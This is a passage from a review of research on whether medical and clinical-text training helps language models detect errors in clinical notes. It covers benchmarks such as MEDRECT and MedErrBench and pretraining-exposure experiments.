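The both-correct rates make the improvement look larger than it was. MedGemma 27B got more than twice as many pairs right as Gemma 3-27B, but much of the increase came from flagging fewer notes. Gemma flagged 85% of the notes with an error and 79% of the correct ones, so it could get at most 21% of pairs right. MedGemma flagged 61% and 44%. It was better at distinguishing the two kinds of note, but on a set with equal numbers of each, it would still have judged only about 59% correctly.

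Medical training therefore seems to have moved the threshold and also slightly improved the models' ability. This gives some support to the exposure explanation, but it doesn't show that the models specifically lacked hospital notes, because the UltraMedical models also improved and their extra training was mainly on medical questions and instructions. The test sets were also based mainly on exam questions, so the study can't show whether medical training helps more with hospital prose.

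On Ma and colleagues' English test, MedGemma 27B detected errors with 54.3% accuracy and MedGemma 4B with 50.5%, while the general model Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro reached 77.9%. Extra medical text can improve a model, but choosing a stronger general model often helps more. Ma and colleagues suggest that medical models learn to recall facts, whereas error checking also requires broader reasoning about language and the ability to handle untidy text.

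### Models trained on hospital notes

Before today's large models, training on hospital notes clearly helped. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared small clinical models with much larger general ones on tasks that required interpreting clinical text. Clinical models with 345 million parameters did substantially better than general models given only instructions and examples in the prompt, even when the clinical models had few labelled examples to learn from. Pretraining on clinical text also let smaller models match or beat much larger ones trained on general text.

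In the largest test of this kind, Jiang, Chen and colleagues at New York University pretrained the Lang1 models, which have 100 million to 7 billion parameters (*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2025). They used 80 billion tokens from the health records of NYU Langone Health and 627 billion from the internet, so about 11% of the training text was clinical.

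They then built a benchmark from 668,331 notes, with five tasks:

- predicting whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days
- predicting whether the patient will die within 30 days
- predicting how long the patient will stay
- coding the patient's other illnesses
- predicting whether an insurer will refuse to pay

The measure was AUROC, on which random guessing scores 50%. For readmission, it is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who wasn't.

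Without training on these tasks, neither the general models nor the specialised ones did well, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7% on every task except predicting death. Training on hospital notes helped only after the models were trained further on the tasks. The one-billion-parameter Lang1 model then beat general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%, even though they had received the same kind of task training. It also beat models up to 671 times its size by 1.66% to 23.66% when they had received no task training.

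Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training on hospital prediction tasks, and that pretraining on hospital records makes this training more efficient. The small model also did well on data from another health system, so it hadn't only learned patterns specific to one hospital.

If error checking works like predicting readmission, adding ordinary notes to pretraining wouldn't be enough without notes whose errors are marked and corrected. But error checking may work differently. Hospitals automatically record whether each patient came back, which gives them an enormous number of labelled examples of readmission, whereas somebody has to find or plant each error in a note. Predicting readmission also doesn't require judging whether the doctor was right.

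General text can substitute for some clinical training. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), researchers trained a language model on coded hospital records, giving it each code as a description in ordinary words. When they replaced the descriptions with arbitrary symbols and repeated the training, AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. The model had evidently used what it had learned about the words in earlier training.

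General models can also do well on some tasks that involve hospital records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters answered 94.8% correctly, and its 7-billion-parameter version answered 50.4% correctly. The records were private and written in Finnish, which is much less common online than English.

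The Finnish result makes it less likely that large models fail on hospital notes because they can't understand them. This fits o1-preview's results on the UW notes, where it caught most of the planted errors and wrongly flagged most of the correct notes. But the Finnish result doesn't show that such models could check the same records for errors, because finding a fact in a record is easier than judging whether a treatment was right.

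### Training on error checking itself

If models underperform because they lack practice with the task, training on a few thousand marked examples should help. Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) tested this in *MEDRECT* on exam texts in Japanese and English.

The Japanese set started with 287 questions from the 2024 and 2025 medical licensing exams. Two language models wrote the answer options into the patients' stories, as MEDEC's annotators had done by hand. Other models removed texts that were too easy or too hard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro removed faulty ones, leaving 663. For the English set, Gemini screened the 597 MS test texts from MEDEC and kept 458.

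Of the 139 English texts that Gemini removed, 98 had an ambiguous error. One text labelled "correct" gave a patient's height as "5 ft 40 in". Another gave an LDL cholesterol of 130, although the patient's other results imply 208. A careful checker would flag both texts and lose marks for doing so.

Models scored better on the screened texts. The F1 score for detecting errors rose from 0.783 to 0.852 for OpenAI's o3 and from 0.780 to 0.818 for GPT-5. Part of the shortfall on the MS texts therefore seems to come from the texts themselves, which gives the difficulty explanation some support. However, doctors did not systematically check Gemini's decisions, and Gemini may have removed some texts that were hard only for models.

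Iwase and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on 5,538 Japanese and 2,439 English examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the working for each one, sometimes with a hint about the answer. The training method, LoRA, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Qwen3-32B can also answer with or without reasoning first, so the study compares the effect of practice with the effect of more computation. The sentence columns cover only texts that contain an error:

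| Checker | F1, Japanese | Sentence, Japanese | F1, English | Sentence, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 0.637 | 48.0% | 0.704 | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.723 | 72.5% | 0.740 | 83.5% |
| The same, after training on the task | 0.743 | 81.5% | 0.728 | 90.9% |
| A program that flags every text | 0.713 | – | 0.693 | – |

Training clearly made the model better at finding the sentence with the error, by 9.0 points in Japanese and 7.4 in English. Its corrections also became more similar to the reference answers, although this may be partly because it learned their style. But its ability to tell whether a text contained an error did not clearly change. Ye and colleagues' experiments with school mathematics had suggested a similar pattern.

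Letting the model reason before answering helped more than training did. It raised the share of errors located by 24.5 percentage points in Japanese and 10.3 in English. The weights, and therefore the training text, were the same in both modes, though some other settings differed. A model can evidently have more ability to check notes than it shows when it answers immediately.

The published accuracy and F1 scores on all 597 MS texts also show that training barely reduced false alarms. Before training, Qwen3-32B flagged about 93% of the texts with errors and about 75% of the correct ones. Afterwards it flagged about 95% and 74%, even though the thousands of training examples included some 1,200 correct English texts.

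Overall accuracy rose only from 60.5% to 62.0%. The rewritten prompt in Myles and colleagues' study had raised the same model's accuracy on these texts by almost ten points without any training. These results suggest that lack of practice was not the main cause of the model's false alarms. Training can still improve flagging, as it did for MediFact's small classifier, which was trained only for that task.

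Iwase and colleagues compare their trained model's 90.6% at finding the wrong sentence in the MS texts with 76.7% and 64.6% for MEDEC's two doctors. This comparison is misleading because the doctors' figures include correct texts, where the right response is to flag nothing, and the model's figure does not. If its false alarms are counted, the trained model scores about 60%, below both doctors.

In the same tests, three medical models found fewer of the wrong sentences in the English texts than two general-purpose models did. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B found 68.3%, MedGemma 27B 64.6% and MedResearcher-R1-32B 61.7%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-5 and 73.3% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. The results show that medical training isn't necessary for finding errors in exam texts, though it may still help, since the models also differ in size and reasoning.

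Strong general models still flagged errors in correct notes. One such note describes a woman with weak shoulders and a rash around her eyes, whose doctors diagnose dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both "corrected" it by adding that her muscle enzymes were raised, which is usual in the disease but wasn't in the note. The trained Qwen3-32B made no changes.

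### Why other languages don't settle the question

Comparing languages seems like a natural way to test exposure, since models train on far more English than Arabic. Ma and colleagues tested 14 models on English, Chinese and Arabic texts in MedErrBench. These are some of their accuracies at detecting errors:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 77.9% | 75.0% | 67.0% |
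| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% | 73.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 54.3% | 60.5% | 55.2% |

Ten of the 14 models did better in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o did best in Arabic. If the three sets were equally hard, this would be strong evidence against the exposure explanation.

Ma and colleagues rated 65% of the English items as hard, compared with 23% of the Chinese and 16% of the Arabic ones. The items aren't translations of each other, and they require different kinds of thinking. Of the English items, 91% need several steps of reasoning, while 61% of the Arabic items only require recalling a fact. The extra difficulty of the English items could easily hide any advantage from training on more English.

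MedRECT's Japanese and English texts come from different exams and contain different mixes of errors, and Iwase and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. A fair comparison of the two languages would translate the same items into each and have doctors check that they remained equally hard.

One model's results show that exposure to a language isn't enough for this task. ALLAM-7B, which was built for Arabic, judged only 7.2% of the Arabic texts correctly, and its accuracy averaged 8.3% across three prompts. Ma and colleagues suggest that it lacked medical training. But guessing would score around 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the model must mostly have failed to give a usable answer.

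### How much exposure might be enough

Training a model on a chosen task after pretraining might make up for a shortage of relevant text in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small models whose entire training text they controlled.

They generated arithmetic problems in the form of short stories. The same calculation could be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so they could change the setting of a problem without changing its logic. The number of operations determined how hard it was. The experiment went as follows:

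1. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Most of the text was problems in a common setting, with 2 to 20 operations.
2. They added a rare setting, but only in its simplest problems, with two operations. They varied its share of the pretraining text.
3. They gave every model the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half in each setting, with up to 20 operations.
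4. They tested the models on the rare setting. Each model had 128 attempts at a problem, and an attempt counted only if every step was correct.

Reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems in the rare setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, though pretraining had included only the simplest problems in that setting. The gain was up to 60 percentage points.

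Zhang and colleagues describe the simple examples as "seeds" that reinforcement learning can build on but can't create. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at one problem and strengthens whatever led to the better ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen. With six attempts per problem, as in this experiment, and a chance p of success on each,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁶.

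The model succeeds at least once on only 0.6% of problems if p is 0.1%, but on about 26% if p is 5%. A little exposure in pretraining could therefore make a large difference to what a model learns later.

This suggests that a modest amount of simple hospital text in pretraining could be enough for post-training to extend skills from exam vignettes to real clinical notes. Developers might not need an enormous number of difficult, expertly corrected examples. If pretraining included no hospital text at all, the gap would be much harder to fix afterwards.

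The result may not carry over to clinical notes, for two reasons. The small models had trained only on arithmetic stories, whereas a commercial model has also trained on case reports, textbooks and sample transcriptions, which may already supply the seeds. A program could also check every step of the arithmetic, which isn't possible for most notes.

Flagging also differs from solving a long problem because a guess is right about half the time. Reinforcement learning would therefore have many correct answers to reward, even if the model understood nothing. It could teach the model how often to flag notes without teaching it which notes are wrong. The argument about seeds applies better to locating and correcting an error, where lucky guesses are rare.

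In another experiment from the same study, Zhang and colleagues added an intermediate stage, called mid-training, in which the model continued ordinary pretraining on problems slightly harder than those it could already solve. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that a hospital could continue pretraining an open-weight model on its own notes before rewarding it for finding errors.

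It is also unclear whether the effect of adding 1% clinical text depends on its share of the training data or on the amount. In the experiment, 1% was 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the 80 billion in NYU Langone's records. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, it would be 100 billion, more than that entire collection. One large hospital could supply enough text if the amount matters, but many hospitals would have to pool their notes if the share does. Zhang and colleagues always used 10 billion training tokens, so their results don't show which matters.
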